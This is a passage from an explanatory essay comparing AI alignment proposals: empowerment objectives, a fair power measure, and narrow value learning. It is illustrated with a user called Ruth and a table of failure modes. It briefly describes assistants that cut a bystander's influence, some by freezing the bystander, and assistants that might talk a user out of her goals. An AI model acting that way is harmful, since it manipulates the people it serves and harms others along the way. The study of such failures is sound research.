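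Protecting one person's options can also take away someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an assistant and a bystander on small grids with movable boxes. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander had less influence than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of layouts. When the assistant instead inferred the user's goal and pursued it, this happened in 49% to 96% of layouts. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the score often helped the bystander, but the user earned less reward.

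Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the usual measure has no clear connection to people's goals and ignores the limits of their rationality. Their alternative draws on Sen's proposal to judge people's lives by what they are able to do. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, let $C_g$ be the probability that she would achieve it if she had it, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

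$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

where the exponent 2 is their suggested setting. It makes two certain options worth more than four coin tosses. Someone who can achieve any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits.

Say Ruth could spend Thursday at the choir, at the cinema, with her neighbour or with the radio. If she can count on all four, she has $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If the first two need a lift that comes half the time, she has $\log_2(0.25+0.25+1+1)\approx 1.32$. Talking her out of the choir doesn't change either number, because neither depends on whether she wants to go. So the assistant gains nothing by making her content with less, and it still gains by finding reliable lifts even if she is already content. It also loses nothing if she gives up the choir while lifts are still available, which a critic of paternalism might think is right.

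When Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores, they give more weight to those with less power, so some losses to a bystander outweigh any possible gain to Ruth. They analyse how such an AI would behave in stylised situations and leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

### Serving smaller wants

In Paul Christiano's *narrow value learning*, an AI learns the concrete wants that serve a person's larger goals and leaves those goals to her. In ambitious value learning, the AI instead tries to work out everything she ultimately cares about, which was the aim of Christiano's thought experiment about a table of everything a person would do.

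A narrow assistant would try to get Ruth to the choir by seven without forming a view on whether singing is good for her. Some of the wants it could serve are more general, such as having money to spend, understanding one's own wants better, or staying in control of one's AI systems. Christiano hopes that an AI could learn these wants well enough to pursue them with all its ingenuity, and that people could think through the larger questions themselves with its help.

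Limiting an AI to narrow tasks helps most with the problem of overly simple models, because such models work best on narrow tasks. Most working systems are already narrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against quality, but they don't expect it to carry over to the rest of someone's life. Narrow value learning still requires assumptions about how people choose, to rule out trivial models.

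An assistant that served Ruth's wish to stay in charge would have a reason not to wear her down. But if it serves only her wish for a lift, it can go wrong in the same two ways as Bob's AI. If it serves her latest wish, it can stop looking for lifts once she has given up. If it serves her first wish, it will keep ordering cars long after she has taken up something else.

Small wants also become pointless when the reason for them goes away. If the choir moved to Ruth's street, she wouldn't need a lift, but the assistant could predict this only if it knew what the lift was for. It would face the same problem with the choir if her friends there left. To handle new situations well, it would have to learn more and more of the larger wants it was supposed to leave to her.

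### What each alternative has to know about Ruth

All of these proposals require an AI to have a model of the person, but they need different models and fail in different ways when those models are wrong.

| What the AI follows or maximises | What it has to model | How a mistake could hurt Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed norms | What she wants, and what counts as wearing her down | It mistakes her disappointment for a change of heart and stops looking for lifts |
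| Well-being, with limits on change | Her preferences and beliefs over time, both with its influence and under the baseline | It assumes she would have left the choir anyway, so it feels no limit on talking her out of it |
| Empowerment | What she does, or would do for each possible goal, and what follows | It counts the choir as within reach, although she is too shy to ask for a lift twice |
| Narrow wants | The purpose of each request | It books a car to a choir that now meets next door |

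Heitzig and Potham's version of empowerment needs the least information about what Ruth wants, but it still needs a planner, which is a rule for how she would act on any goal she might have. It therefore drops the reward function from the model of a person and keeps the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't determine the planner either.

But a planner is easier to test than the limits on change, because researchers can give people a goal and watch how they pursue it, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they gave their Minecraft players a blueprint. The limits on change depend on what Ruth would have wanted if her assistant had behaved differently, which nobody can observe.
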